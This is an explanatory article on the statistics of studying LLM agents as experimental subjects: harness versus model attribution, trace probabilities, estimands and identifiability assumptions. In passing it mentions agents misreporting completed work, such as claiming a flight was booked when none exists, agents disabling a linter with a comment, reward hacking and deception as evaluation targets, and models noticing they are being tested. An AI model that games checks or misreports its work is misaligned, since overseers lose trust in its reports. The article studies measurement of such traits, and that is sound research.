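# LLM agents as experimental subjects: formal models and the assumptions needed to infer their traits

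## What does it mean to use an LLM agent as an experimental subject?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, write code and follow instructions, but on its own it only produces text. An LLM agent is such a model placed inside software that can act on that text, such as by running a command, searching the web or changing a file. Researchers now run controlled experiments on these agents, much as psychologists do on people and animals. They give an agent a task, vary something about the situation, record what happens, and report that one agent is more diligent, more cautious or more willing to deceive than another.

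An LLM agent is an odd experimental subject because its behavior comes jointly from the model, the software around it, the tools it can use and the task. Calling the model "diligent" attributes all of that behavior to the model alone. To judge when this is justified, we need to know the parts.

### One agent fixing one bug

In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a coding agent has to fix a security hole that lets anyone into a web application if they leave the password field empty. Suppose the agent runs on something like Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, whose workings Bolin describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

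Before the model receives a user's request, software places it at the end of a much longer text that contains general instructions, a description of each tool, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the current folder. This software is the *harness* (some authors say *scaffold*). It builds the model's context, passes on its tool calls, handles errors and determines when to stop. The *model* is only the trained network, which here means its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the setting for how much reasoning it does before it answers.

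The model's first output is a request to read the files that handle logins. Because a model can only produce text and cannot open files itself, the request names a *tool*, here a file reader, and what to apply it to. The harness runs the tool, appends the files' contents to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model, so the text grows with each step. The model's second output requests an edit. The harness carries it out, adding a new check to the application's source code, which is outside the conversation. The source code, the task and whatever else the agent can read or alter make up the *environment*.

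The model's next output may call a tool to run the test suite and check the repair. Or it may contain only a message that the bug is fixed, and in Codex a message with no tool call ends the turn. An agent that skips its tests has produced this closing message one step early. The model may generally tend to do this, but the cause could also be that the harness's instructions never mention tests or that the test tool has a poor description. Codex also replaces a long history with a shorter version once it passes a set length, which could conceivably remove a reminder to run the tests.

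The *trace* is the record of the run, including its prompts, messages, tool calls and their results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The trace matters more than the outcome for a question about diligence, because the repaired code can look the same whether or not the agent tested it. But traces can be incomplete. Codex stores the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted block, so a researcher can read every command but only a summary of the reasoning that preceded it.

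Writers use the word "agent" for different parts of this arrangement. Bolin uses it for the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic LLM as the LLM together with its harness, and Anthropic likewise holds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the two working together. *System* is a less ambiguous name for the model with its harness and tools, which is also what a company deploys.

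### Standing in for people, or studied for its own sake

LLMs have two roles in behavioural experiments. In one, the model replaces a person. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher gives the model an age, a gender and an education, presents an experimental condition, and has it predict how a person of that kind would respond. These predictions are about people, so they have to be checked against human data. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, covering 156 published studies, LLMs reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But where the human samples had shown no significant effect, LLMs showed one in up to 83% of cases, depending on the model. A model that shows effects so often when people don't is a poor guide to which effects are real.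 *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) states the general problem as determining the conditions under which outcomes generated by an LLM reveal a treatment's effect on people.

In the other role, the researcher wants to learn about the model or agent itself, which need not resemble anyone. This changes how a result is interpreted. Aher and colleagues, whose work *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reviews, reproduced classic human experiments with LLMs and found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which the LLMs gave more accurate answers than people do. This is an error in the instrument if the study is about people, but a finding if it is about models. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) likewise says that whether an agent has to resemble humans depends on the claim. The word "subject" can refer to either role. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in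 Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) uses the category "LLMs as Subjects" for virtual replacements for human participants, whereas in claims about an agent's traits, the subject is the thing that the conclusion is about.

This second use goes back to 2019, when Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field called machine behaviour. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, it was to study intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioral patterns and ecology". Even an engineer who knew everything about an LLM's architecture and training data might be unable to predict its response to a new situation, so researchers have to observe its behaviour. In *Machine Psychology* (2023), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues argued for doing this with experiments borrowed from psychology. Software followed, such as *MacBehaviour* (2024), a package for running behavioural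 experiments on LLMs from the statistics language R.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) warns that many psychological tasks carry cultural assumptions that do not transfer cleanly to machines, that the test items may already be in the training data, and that an LLM has no lived experience. These worries apply to bare models as much as to agents. In the game-theory experiments that van Duijn and colleagues review, the subjects were typically bare models prompted with a script, and their behaviour was the text they produced. An agent's behaviour can also include the commands it issues while working towards a result, and these pass through a harness that someone else has written.

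### The laboratory rat

*LLM Agents as Programmable Subjects* (Koley and Thiruvengadam, 2025) proposes treating LLM agents as laboratory subjects. It is a short preprint that has not been peer reviewed and reports no experimental results. Koley and Thiruvengadam compare an agent to a laboratory rat, whose genes, diet, surroundings and stimuli biologists control to isolate one factor at a time. Researchers would similarly fix an agent's base model, goals, constraints, tools and memory, place it in a controlled environment (a game, a simulated marketplace, a company's accounts), change one thing and observe. Koley and Thiruvengadam call an agent configured for this purpose a programmable subject. They hope to learn which traits come with a given model, for instance whether it is lazy but smart, or diligent but prone to overthinking.

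In some respects, an LLM agent would make a better subject than a living participant. Koley and Thiruvengadam point out that a researcher can run thousands of experiments in parallel, repeat them from the same configuration, and try scenarios that would be unethical with living participants.

The analogy to an animal in a cage breaks down because the boundary between an LLM agent and its environment is unclear. A rat moved to another cage keeps its eyes, muscles and memory, so an experimenter can vary the cage without changing the rat. A model without its harness cannot read or change files, and it has no record of what happened a minute ago. The harness supplies these abilities, and to that extent it is part of the subject's body. But the harness also acts as the cage, since it sets which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission and when the run ends. Often the same piece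 of text does both jobs. The note on permissions in Codex describes the agent's limits, and it is also part of what the model reads before it produces anything. The preprint does not settle where the boundary lies, because its prose treats the environment as separate from the subject while its formal definition counts the environment among the subject's components.

According to Bolin, for example, Codex by default uses instructions specific to each model, so a researcher who switches only the model also changes the prompt. A configuration setting allows the same instructions for every model. This removes one difference, but those instructions may suit some models better than others.

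One reply is that the boundary does not matter, since the trait belongs to the whole assembly. Van Duijn and colleagues give this some support. They describe a harness that turned failed coordination in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, into reasonable play by adding explicit reasoning and verification steps. They also mention the philosophers' argument that a notebook its owner reliably consults is part of the owner's thinking. The reply is right for some purposes, but it gives up Koley and Thiruvengadam's goal of learning which traits are inherent in an LLM and not only in one assembly that contains it.

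### Traits, and who wants them measured

A *trait* is a tendency that recurs across tasks and settings and distinguishes one model or system from another. One skipped test does not establish a trait, and a habit of skipping tests in a single repository may reflect only that repository. If all agents skipped tests equally often, the rate would describe the task rather than any of the agents. Koley and Thiruvengadam add the condition that nobody programmed the tendency in, since an agent that behaves cautiously when instructed to has shown only that it follows instructions. Their examples, which are all tendencies rather than abilities, are laziness (reaching the goal by shortcuts, with minimal effort), diligence (thorough exploration) and deceptiveness (misusing tools or information for a hidden sub-goal).

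Developers want such measurements because they keep changing their products. According to Anthropic, a team without systematic tests learns from complaints that its agent "feels worse" and then has to guess why. When a new model comes out, such a team needs weeks to check it, while a team with tests can upgrade in days. The behaviours tested can be ordinary. Anthropic tested its coding agent for over-engineering, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests checking whether an agent runs the validator before it declares a build file complete, and whether it asks a question or guesses when the request is vague. These developers usually keep the harness and want to know what a different model would do inside it.

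Risk evaluators have a harder task. They look for deception, power-seeking or reward hacking (scoring well on the measure of success while missing its purpose) before a model goes into use, but other people will then run that model in harnesses the evaluators have never seen. A finding that holds in only one harness is of limited help to them. Users choosing a coding agent have the easiest task, because they use the whole system and don't need to know which part makes it diligent.

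### Thirty per cent and ten per cent

Suppose that, on the same tasks, agent A skips its tests in 30% of runs and agent B in 10%. The two agents use different models and different harnesses. Is A's model less diligent than B's?

More runs will measure the gap between A and B more precisely, but they will not explain why A skips its tests more often. With 100 independent runs of each agent, the gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points; with 10,000 runs of each, the margin shrinks to about one point. Each agent's model has only been run with its own harness, so the runs cannot show whether the model or the harness causes the gap. The informative pairings are A's model with B's harness and B's model with A's harness, which nobody has run. The table gives four possible explanations for the gap and the rate of skipped tests that each implies for those two pairings.

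| What produces the gap | A's model in B's harness | B's model in A's harness |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 30% | 10% |
| The harness alone | 10% | 30% |
| Each contributes half | 20% | 20% |
| Only B's model and B's harness in combination | 30% | 30% |

All four accounts predict the same data for A and B as they stand. In statistical terms, the model's contribution is not *identifiable* from these data, because it could take different values without changing what the experimenter observes. The total difference between the two systems is identifiable, which is enough for a user choosing between A and B. The developer and the evaluator need either a different kind of run, such as A's model in B's harness, or an assumption that fills the empty cells, such as that the choice of harness does not affect testing. Such an assumption may well be true, but the 30% and 10% figures provide no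 evidence for it.

Misplaced credit of this kind also occurs in practice. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* relays an account from Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, of a new model that appeared to outperform its predecessor on a database-query task. The new model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a query returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the evaluation harness. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The story is second-hand and comes without figures, but the older model had presumably been losing points to the same defect. If so, much of the new model's advantage depended on the defect even though both models were tested on the same harness.

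## How is an agent written down as a formal object?

The four explanations of the gap between agents A and B imply different results if A's model were run in B's harness. To state them exactly, we need notation for an agent's parts, for the record a run leaves, and for runs that nobody has carried out. Koley and Thiruvengadam provide notation for the parts and the record.

### Seven components and a protocol

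Koley and Thiruvengadam write a programmable subject as

S = (M, Π, T, M, E, C, G)

The first M is the base LLM. Π is "policy construction", meaning prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). T is the set of tools. The second M is the memory architecture, which determines what the agent stores and how it retrieves or forgets it. E is the environment. C is the set of constraints, such as time limits and rules of interaction. G is the set of goals, which range from solving a puzzle to "staying alive".

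An experimental protocol is

P = (init, intervene, observe, H)

The first three names suggest the starting state, the changes the experimenter makes and what the experimenter records. Koley and Thiruvengadam do not define H, which is presumably the horizon, the point at which a run ends. Applying the protocol to a subject generates a trace τ, from which they estimate a trait φ:

φ̂ = f(τ; Θ)

Here f is a scoring rule specific to the test, and Θ presumably stands for its settings. For example, one proposed rule for telling laziness from diligence scores how deeply and widely the agent searches.

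The seven components are a useful checklist of what to report, but they are harder to reason with. The model and the memory share a letter, which is a minor problem that new notation fixes. A more serious problem is that Π covers both fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which does not, so a change in Π can mean a different model or a different harness. The harness has no entry of its own and is split between Π, the memory and the constraints. The environment is also part of the subject, so an agent that moves to another repository becomes a different subject by definition. A trait has to recur across settings, so the notation needs a subject that can stay the same while its setting changes.

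The largest gap is the lack of a probability distribution over traces. Without one, φ is just the output of f, and there is no true value to compare an estimate against. Koley and Thiruvengadam add four assumptions under which they think researchers can infer traits, but nobody can prove that a trait is identifiable from the distribution of traces without first specifying that distribution.

### The probability of a trace

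*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can supply most of what is missing. This position paper argues that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. It describes an agent as a closed-loop system, meaning that the system's output feeds back into its input. At each step, the agent's state consists of the full context window and any persistent memory. The harness selects context from this state and passes it to the model. The model's output is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on its weights and that context. The environment responds, and the harness filters the response and updates the state.

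Zhang and colleagues do not write down the probability of a whole trace, but it follows from their account once the environment has a rule too. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a paper on training agents by imitation, has a suitable one: the environment's next state depends on its previous state and the agent's action, and the response depends on the new state and the action. Multiplying the probabilities over all steps gives

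P(τ | m, h, k, e) = ∏ₜ P(cₜ | rₜ₋₁ ; h) · P(aₜ | cₜ ; m) · P(oₜ | rₜ₋₁, aₜ ; k, e)

The configuration consists of a model m, a harness h, a toolkit k and an environment e, which includes the task. At step t, cₜ is the context, aₜ is the model's output, oₜ is the response to that output, and rₜ₋₁ is the record of everything before that step. ∏ₜ means "multiply over all steps", and the letter after each semicolon shows which part of the configuration determines that factor.

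**The harness factor**, P(cₜ | rₜ₋₁ ; h), is the probability that the harness builds context cₜ from the record so far, rₜ₋₁. It is usually 1 for one context and 0 for all others, because the same software builds the same text from the same record. It can fall between 0 and 1 if the harness uses a language model to summarise old steps. The factor also covers stopping, because the harness can end the run at each step. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, the harness only appends each output and response to the existing text, so the context is the same as the record and the equations leave the factor out. This makes it easy to overlook that a harness could build the context differently.

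Harnesses can differ even when the weights are the same. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for agents, compares keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the context with deleting it before every call. Keeping the reasoning improved results across agentic benchmarks, most of all in long searches and software engineering.

**The model factor**, P(aₜ | cₜ ; m), is the only factor that depends on the weights, and it contains no h, k or e. A harness can therefore influence the model only through the contexts it builds, and two harnesses that build the same context get the same distribution of outputs. A trait of the model must be a feature of this factor over many contexts, but an experiment shows the factor only at the contexts that came up. If B's harness always includes a reminder to run the tests and A's never does, the data on the two models come from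 contexts that do not overlap, which is why more runs of A and B could not show whose model was less diligent.

**The environment factor**, P(oₜ | rₜ₋₁, aₜ ; k, e), is the probability of the response. It is close to 1 for a fixed test suite in a fixed repository, but for a live website it is spread over more possible responses. The trace may omit part of the environment's state, such as files the agent never opened, so the factor conditions on the whole record, not only the latest output. If a harness can block or rewrite a call before it reaches the tool, the trace needs a separate entry for the call that the harness actually ran, with its own harness factor. Otherwise a command that the harness refused will look like one that the environment rejected.

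Of Koley and Thiruvengadam's components, the base model and any fine-tuning belong to m. Prompts, memory and constraints belong mostly to h, and tools to k. The environment and the goals belong to e, although goals reach the model only as text in its context.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* divides an agent differently. It sets the boundary at the model's text generation and counts context management, tool execution and memory as part of the environment, which merges the harness and environment factors into one. This suits the developers' goal of training one model inside hundreds of harnesses, some of which expose only the contexts they send. The division is less useful for studying traits, because rewording the prompt and moving to another repository become the same kind of change.

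Writing the steps in order also shows what information a judge may use when rating one of them. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) criticises giving an LLM judge the entire trace and its outcome, then asking which step was at fault. Later steps are partly effects of the step under review, and conditioning on an action's effects biases the estimate of what the action did. For example, a judge who knows that a repair worked may excuse an agent that skipped its tests and got lucky. The paper proposes judging each step only from the record that preceded it.

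### Three estimands

The trace probability is defined for any configuration, including those nobody has run. Let Y(m, h, k, e) be the outcome a run would have under the configuration (m, h, k, e), for instance 1 if the agent skips its tests and 0 if it runs them. Statisticians call this a potential outcome. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) uses the same idea for single components of a system, such as a prompt template or a retriever.

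Two runs of the same configuration can differ. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Shuyang Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, attributes this to random sampling of the model's output, the servers and variation in the environment. The useful quantity is therefore the average outcome, μ(m, h, k, e), with each possible trace weighted by its probability. In the earlier example, μ was 30% for agent A and 10% for agent B.

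The question "Is model m less diligent than model m′?" can then refer to at least three estimands, meaning exact quantities that a study could aim to measure.

| Estimand | Definition | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Average model effect | The mean over harnesses h of μ(m, h, k, e) − μ(m′, h, k, e) | A risk evaluator who does not know which harness people will use |
| Fixed-harness effect | μ(m, h*, k, e) − μ(m′, h*, k, e) for one chosen harness h* | A developer who is replacing the model in an existing product |
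| System performance | μ(m, h, k, e) | A user choosing between finished agents |

Defining the average model effect requires specifying which harnesses it covers and how much weight each one gets. Zhang and colleagues list this among their open questions, since the field has no standard way to sample harnesses or to measure how different two of them are. The same problem arises for tools and tasks if the claim is meant to cover those too. The fixed-harness effect avoids the problem but applies only to that harness. The two effects are equal if the difference between the models is the same in every harness. If the difference varies, there is an *interaction* between model and harness.

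Published scores usually describe the whole system. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) treats a leaderboard row as a description of a base model together with its scaffold, tools, prompts, stopping rule and budget. A claim about the model alone requires a suitable experimental design, such as one that tests each model in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models.

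The outcome Y also needs a precise definition, because the same agents can get different scores or rankings depending on how it is measured. Huang gives an example from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark with both human and automatic labels for the same agents' runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' labels, whereas GPT-4o ranked first under labels from GPT-4o-mini. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by about 18 to 20 percentage points over a single attempt.

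### A coding agent and a linter

Koley and Thiruvengadam outline, but have not run, an experiment on whether coding agents obey a linter, a program that checks source code against a set of rules without running it. The agents would also have a tool for executing code. The experiment would vary the phrasing of the goal (strict, ambiguous or with two objectives), the cost of using the tool (0, 0.05 or 0.10) and the probability of an audit (0, 0.3 or 0.8), for three model families and five random seeds. They call this a 3 × 3 design, but three factors with three levels each make 27 conditions, or 405 runs across the three families and five seeds.

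In the notation above, the model family is m, the goal's phrasing is text that h places in the context, the cost belongs to k, and the audits belong to e. The model factor depends only on the context, so the audit probability can affect the model's output only if it gets into the context, either as a sentence in the instructions or through the results of earlier audits. If nobody tells the agent about audits, its output must have the same distribution whether the audit probability is 0 or 0.8, until the first audit occurs. The outline does not say how the agent would find out about audits.

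Suppose the linter forbids functions longer than 40 lines. In one run, the context c₁ contains the rule, a bug report and the descriptions of the tools. The output a₁ is a request to read a file, and o₁ is the file's text. The output a₂ is an edit that fixes the bug but lengthens a function to 55 lines, and o₂ contains the linter's warning.

The next step depends on c₃. Harness h₁ copies the full warning into the context, while h₂ truncates long tool outputs, so the warning reaches the context in only half of the runs. A model that receives the warning can split the function in two or add a comment that disables the linter. Let Y be 1 if the final code breaks the rule or disables the linter, and 0 otherwise.

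Suppose that, after a warning, model m leaves the long function in place in 10% of runs and model m′ does so in 30%. Without a warning, both models leave it in place in 80% of runs. In h₂, the violation rate is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45% for m and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% for m′.

| Violation rate μ | Harness h₁ | Harness h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Model m | 10% | 45% |
| Model m′ | 30% | 55% |

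The fixed-harness effect is 20 percentage points in h₁ and 10 points in h₂, both in favour of m. The average model effect is 15 points if the two harnesses count equally, but 11 points if nine out of ten users run h₂. However, a product that runs m in h₂ has a higher violation rate (45%) than one that runs m′ in h₁ (30%). Anyone who tested only those two products and attributed the difference to the models would wrongly conclude that m′ is more obedient, although m is more obedient in both harnesses.

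The model factors are identical in the two columns. The interaction arises only because h₂ builds contexts without the warning, where the models do not differ. So when results show an interaction, the harness may have changed only how often the model is in a situation where its tendencies matter, and not the tendencies themselves.

The choice of outcome measure can also mislead. Koley and Thiruvengadam's primary measure is violations per minute, which depends on server speed as well as the agent's behavior. A model that takes twice as long over the same actions would appear twice as obedient, and a run that exhausts its budget before the first edit has no violations. Shuyang Zhang recommends adopting a rule from clinical trial guidelines, which require researchers to specify how they will handle events that interrupt a treatment. For agents, such events include infrastructure failures and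 running out of steps or tokens.

### What does the trait belong to?

The notation does not specify which part of a configuration is the subject and which is the setting. If the weights are the subject, the trait should recur when anything else changes, including the harness and the reasoning-effort setting. This is the most ambitious choice and needs the most varied data. If the system is the subject, m, h and k stay fixed and the trait only has to recur across tasks. A claim about a system is much easier to support, but it may no longer hold after the developer rewrites a prompt.

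A third candidate is the persona, the character that a prompt sets up. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, treat an agent as distinct from the LLM beneath it and created by a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", so one set of weights can host many agents. They define an agent's identity as the attributes that stay within a small distance of their earlier values over the period of interest, and they propose five metrics for it. One, "identifiability", is the share of fresh copies of the agent that describe themselves, for example by name and role, as the prompt specifies. It is unrelated to the statistical term. The other four measure recall within a session, agreement between answers to paraphrased questions, stability across sessions, and recovery after a disturbance.

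Under this view, the prompt that defines the persona counts as part of the subject rather than the harness. Early results are mixed on whether a prompt can keep a subject's identity consistent. Perrier and Bennett ran five small experiments, mainly with GPT-4o-mini. They found zero identifiability in all five, but note that a less strict matching rule might give a higher score. Stability across sessions was perfect in three. Within a single run, the agent's role had moved considerably from its starting description by the sixth turn, while its catchphrase had barely changed.

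A stable self-description did not guarantee stable behaviour. In one experiment, the agent had perfect scores for stability across sessions both with and without a retrieval memory, but it planned better without one. These demonstrations used one small model and are too few to show how personas behave in general, but they suggest that a researcher who wants to attribute caution to a persona should measure what it does as well as how it describes itself. Koley and Thiruvengadam, who would let researchers program personality facets into a subject, also concede that prompting cannot yet ensure that these facets consistently drive the agent's decisions.

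A single run cannot have a trait, but it can still be the unit of observation. The models' average rates do not determine whether a particular run would have obeyed the linter with the other model. Suppose two models each break the rule in half of their runs on the same task, and each run of one is paired with a run of the other. If the runs are independent, the second model alone will break the rule in 25% of pairs. By Shuyang Zhang's reasoning, that figure could be anywhere from 0 to 50% with each model's rate unchanged, depending on how the experimenter links the random draws in the two runs, for instance by giving them the same seed.

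## Which assumptions would let a trait be inferred from behaviour?

The formula gives the probability of a trace under a given model. Inferring a trait means reasoning from behaviour back to the model, but more than one model could have produced the same behaviour. Assumptions help by ruling out some of those models. Even if all four of Koley and Thiruvengadam's assumptions held for agents A and B, though, it would still be unclear whose model is less diligent.

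### The definition of identifiability

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, start from a "statistical universe", the set of all states of affairs that the researcher's assumptions allow. For each state s, λ(s) is what the researcher would observe and θ(s) is the quantity the researcher wants. The quantity θ is identifiable from λ if, for any two states s and s′ in the universe,

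λ(s) = λ(s′) implies θ(s) = θ(s′)

In other words, if two states of affairs look the same, they must also give the same answer.

In an agent experiment, a state s specifies how every combination of model, harness and environment would behave. λ(s) is the distribution of recorded traces for the combinations the experimenter runs, and θ(s) might be the average model effect.

Because λ(s) is a distribution rather than a sample, the definition excludes sampling error. Basse and Bojinov credit this approach to the economist Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished the problems of finite samples from limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations". More runs of the same kind therefore cannot make a quantity identifiable. To do that, the researcher must either add an assumption, which removes states from the universe, or do a new kind of run, which makes some states distinguishable.

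Proving that a quantity is not identifiable is often easy. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) points out that it is enough to find two sets of parameters that imply the same data but different values of the effect.

### Statistical, causal and construct questions

A reported trait raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

*Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) calls a parameter identifiable if distinct values of it imply distinct distributions of the data. This is a statistical property, and an identifiable parameter need not describe the effect of anything. For example, a researcher could compare the violation rate in runs where a coding agent called the linter with the rate in runs where it did not. With enough runs, the researcher could estimate this difference very precisely, but it might not be the linter's effect, because the agent chose when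 to call the linter and may have done so mostly on difficult edits.

Shuyang Zhang describes a real case of this problem, from a study by Cho and Park of agents that can retrieve skills, meaning reusable instructions. The agent succeeded more often in runs where it retrieved a skill than in runs where it did not. Yet on the tasks where retrieval occurred, the agent did worse than in paired runs with skills disabled. The tasks with retrieval and those without it differed substantially in difficulty. Even the paired comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the same chance events may affect both whether the agent retrieves a skill and whether it succeeds.

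The causal question is whether changing the configuration would change the outcome. *What can be estimated?* (2019) treats causal identifiability as a special case of the general definition of identifiability, so the same test applies, but the answer depends on runs that nobody carried out. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the variation in agent leaderboard scores is associated with the scaffold, but they state that their data do not support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

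The construct question is whether a score measures the trait it is named after. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on LLMs, cites a demanding criterion from Borsboom and colleagues that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. The rate at which an agent skips tests can be measured precisely, and swapping the model can cause it to change, but it can still be a poor measure of diligence. For example, the model may skip tests because its training never included a test tool, yet read every relevant file before it edits one.

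Researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, to extract the "capabilities" of LLMs from benchmark results. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted this kind of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for the LLM's size. The factor was a real pattern in the scores, but calling it a capability would have been misleading.

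Psychometricians usually study what scores mean, while experimenters study cause and effect. Lin argues that research on LLMs as subjects needs both approaches, because the same output often serves as the measurement of a trait and as the outcome of an experiment.

### The four assumptions in the preprint

*Instrumentation adequacy* means that the log captures enough of each run to compute the trait score. If g(τ) is the part of trace τ that the log keeps, then any two traces with the same g(τ) must have the same score f(τ; Θ). This is the definition of identifiability applied to a single run. Whether a log is adequate therefore depends on the trait. The final code is enough to count overlong functions, but not to determine whether the agent ran its tests.

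Koley and Thiruvengadam propose logging actions, tool inputs and outputs, prompts, random seeds, versions and costs. This is adequate only if "prompts" includes the context exactly as the harness sent it at each step. In the linter example, one harness cut the linter's warning from the context in half of the runs. A log with the linter's full output but not the shortened context would show a warning in every run. An analyst would then conclude that model m ignores 45% of warnings, when it ignores 10% of those it receives.

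A log can also miss events outside the harness. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a provider's content filter may reject a request before the model generates anything. A metric based only on final answers would count the rejection as the model's failure, and researchers studying diligence might count it as a skipped test.

*Exogenous interventions* are manipulations, such as changes in a tool's cost, that are independent of unobserved causes of the outcome. Let Z be the condition a run receives and Y(z) its potential outcome under condition z. Z must be independent of all the Y(z). Suppose a company audits 80% of runs in repositories with many past violations and no runs elsewhere. The audited repositories will probably still have more violations than the others, even if audits reduce violations. Assigning audits at random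 would remove this problem.

*Context invariance* means that harmless changes, such as paraphrases, do not alter what the experiment measures. In the trace model, replacing a context c with a reworded version b(c) must leave the expected score unchanged. Suppose model m breaks a rule in 10% of runs and m′ in 30% when the rule is labelled "Rule 1", but the rates swap when the label is "(A)". The label then determines which model seems more obedient. Lin cites a study in which a similar relabelling reversed many of GPT models' apparent moral preferences.

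This assumption requires the researcher to list the harmless changes in advance. If "harmless" just means "does not affect the score", the assumption is true by definition and no result could contradict it. Choosing the changes takes judgement, since even a cosmetic one might make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. A less strict alternative is to define the trait as the average score over many wordings, which allows the score to vary between them.

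*Stationarity* means that no undeclared update changes the model during an episode. In the trace formula, the same m must appear in the model factor at every step. If a provider replaces the weights after step 10 of a 20-step run, the score comes from a mixture of two models. An agent that becomes careless as its context fills up does not violate stationarity, because the model factor already depends on the context.

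Koley and Thiruvengadam assume that the model is stationary within each episode, but that period is too short. If all the unaudited runs take place on Monday and all the audited runs on Friday, with a model update on Wednesday, the assumption holds, yet the comparison can't separate the effect of audits from the effect of the update.

### Five missing conditions

Suppose that agents A and B have complete logs, the experimenter randomises audits within each agent, paraphrases make no difference and both models' weights stay frozen. The four accounts of the gap between A and B still fit the data equally well, because nobody has run the two crossed pairings. Inferring a trait requires at least five more conditions.

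Separating models from harnesses requires **overlap**, meaning that some models run in more than one harness and the models have harnesses in common. The corresponding requirement in causal inference is positivity. Its strict form, which *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* describes as a common assumption, requires every combination of the observed variables to have a probability above zero. For A and B, two of the four combinations of model and harness have probability zero.

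Running every model in one shared harness uses fewer resources, but it identifies only the fixed-harness effect. Zhu and colleagues compare this approach to testing two airfoils in a wind tunnel, where the results hold for the conditions in the tunnel.

**Runs must not interfere with each other.** The outcome of a run must depend only on that run's own configuration. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* makes this assumption for its simulated participants, where it holds by construction. Agents that share a repository can violate it. For example, one run may add a comment that disables the linter, so the next run starts with the linter off.

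**Treatments must be well defined.** The name of a condition must refer to one thing, or to several versions with the same effect. "Audit probability 0.8" could mean a sentence in the instructions or a series of actual audits. "The same tool" can also be ambiguous, because an experimenter may have to describe it differently to different models. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls requires a tool's description to mark every property as mandatory, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual description format.

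The model may also infer more from a treatment than the experimenter intended, a problem that Lin calls background-reconstruction confounding. For example, a sentence about frequent audits may lead a model to treat the code as safety-critical. Randomising the sentence then identifies the combined effect of everything the model infers from it, which may differ from the effect of being audited.

**A scoring rule that is valid for every model.** Suppose a judge detects a share s of true violations and wrongly flags a share q of clean runs. If the true violation rate is p, the reported rate is

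s × p + q × (1 − p)

Two models might each break the rule in 20% of runs. If the judge never flags a clean run but detects 90% of one model's violations and only 60% of the other's, it will report rates of 18% and 12%, a difference caused entirely by the judge.

Comparison with human labels can reveal this. For *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, two people independently labelled 300 runs sampled across benchmarks and agents, and a third resolved disagreements. Agreement between the default LLM judge and the human labels had a Cohen's κ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even with high overall agreement, the judge could make more errors on one model than on others, so comparing models requires its error rates for each model.

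A model's advantage can vary between harnesses, as Hardy and colleagues found on some benchmarks. To handle this interaction, the researcher has to assume that the advantage is constant, average it across harnesses with stated weights, or report it separately for each harness.

### What randomisation delivers

Randomisation identifies one useful quantity with few assumptions. Fix a system and a set of tasks. For each run, toss a coin to decide whether the instructions include a sentence about audits (Z = 1) or omit it (Z = 0). Let Y be 1 if the agent breaks the linter's rule and 0 otherwise. Then

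E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]
= E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]
= E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The first line is the difference between the two observed violation rates. The second line follows if the treatments are well defined and the runs do not interfere with one another, because each run's observed outcome is then its potential outcome under the condition it received. The third line follows from randomisation, which makes the potential outcomes independent of the coin toss. The result is the average effect of the sentence on this system over these tasks. The argument holds even if the model cannot be understood and another wording would have a different effect.

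Like the models' average rates, this does not determine what a single run would have done otherwise. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* criticises ablation studies, which remove part of an agent and compare results, because most of them estimate the effects of interventions but describe their findings in counterfactual language.

The average effect depends on the harness as well as the model, so it is not a trait of the model either. Suppose the sentence lowers the violation rate from 30% to 20% in one system but leaves it at 10% in another. The second system's harness may cut the sentence from every context, in which case the effect would be zero for any model in that harness. The difference between the systems therefore doesn't show that the first model responds to oversight and the second does not.

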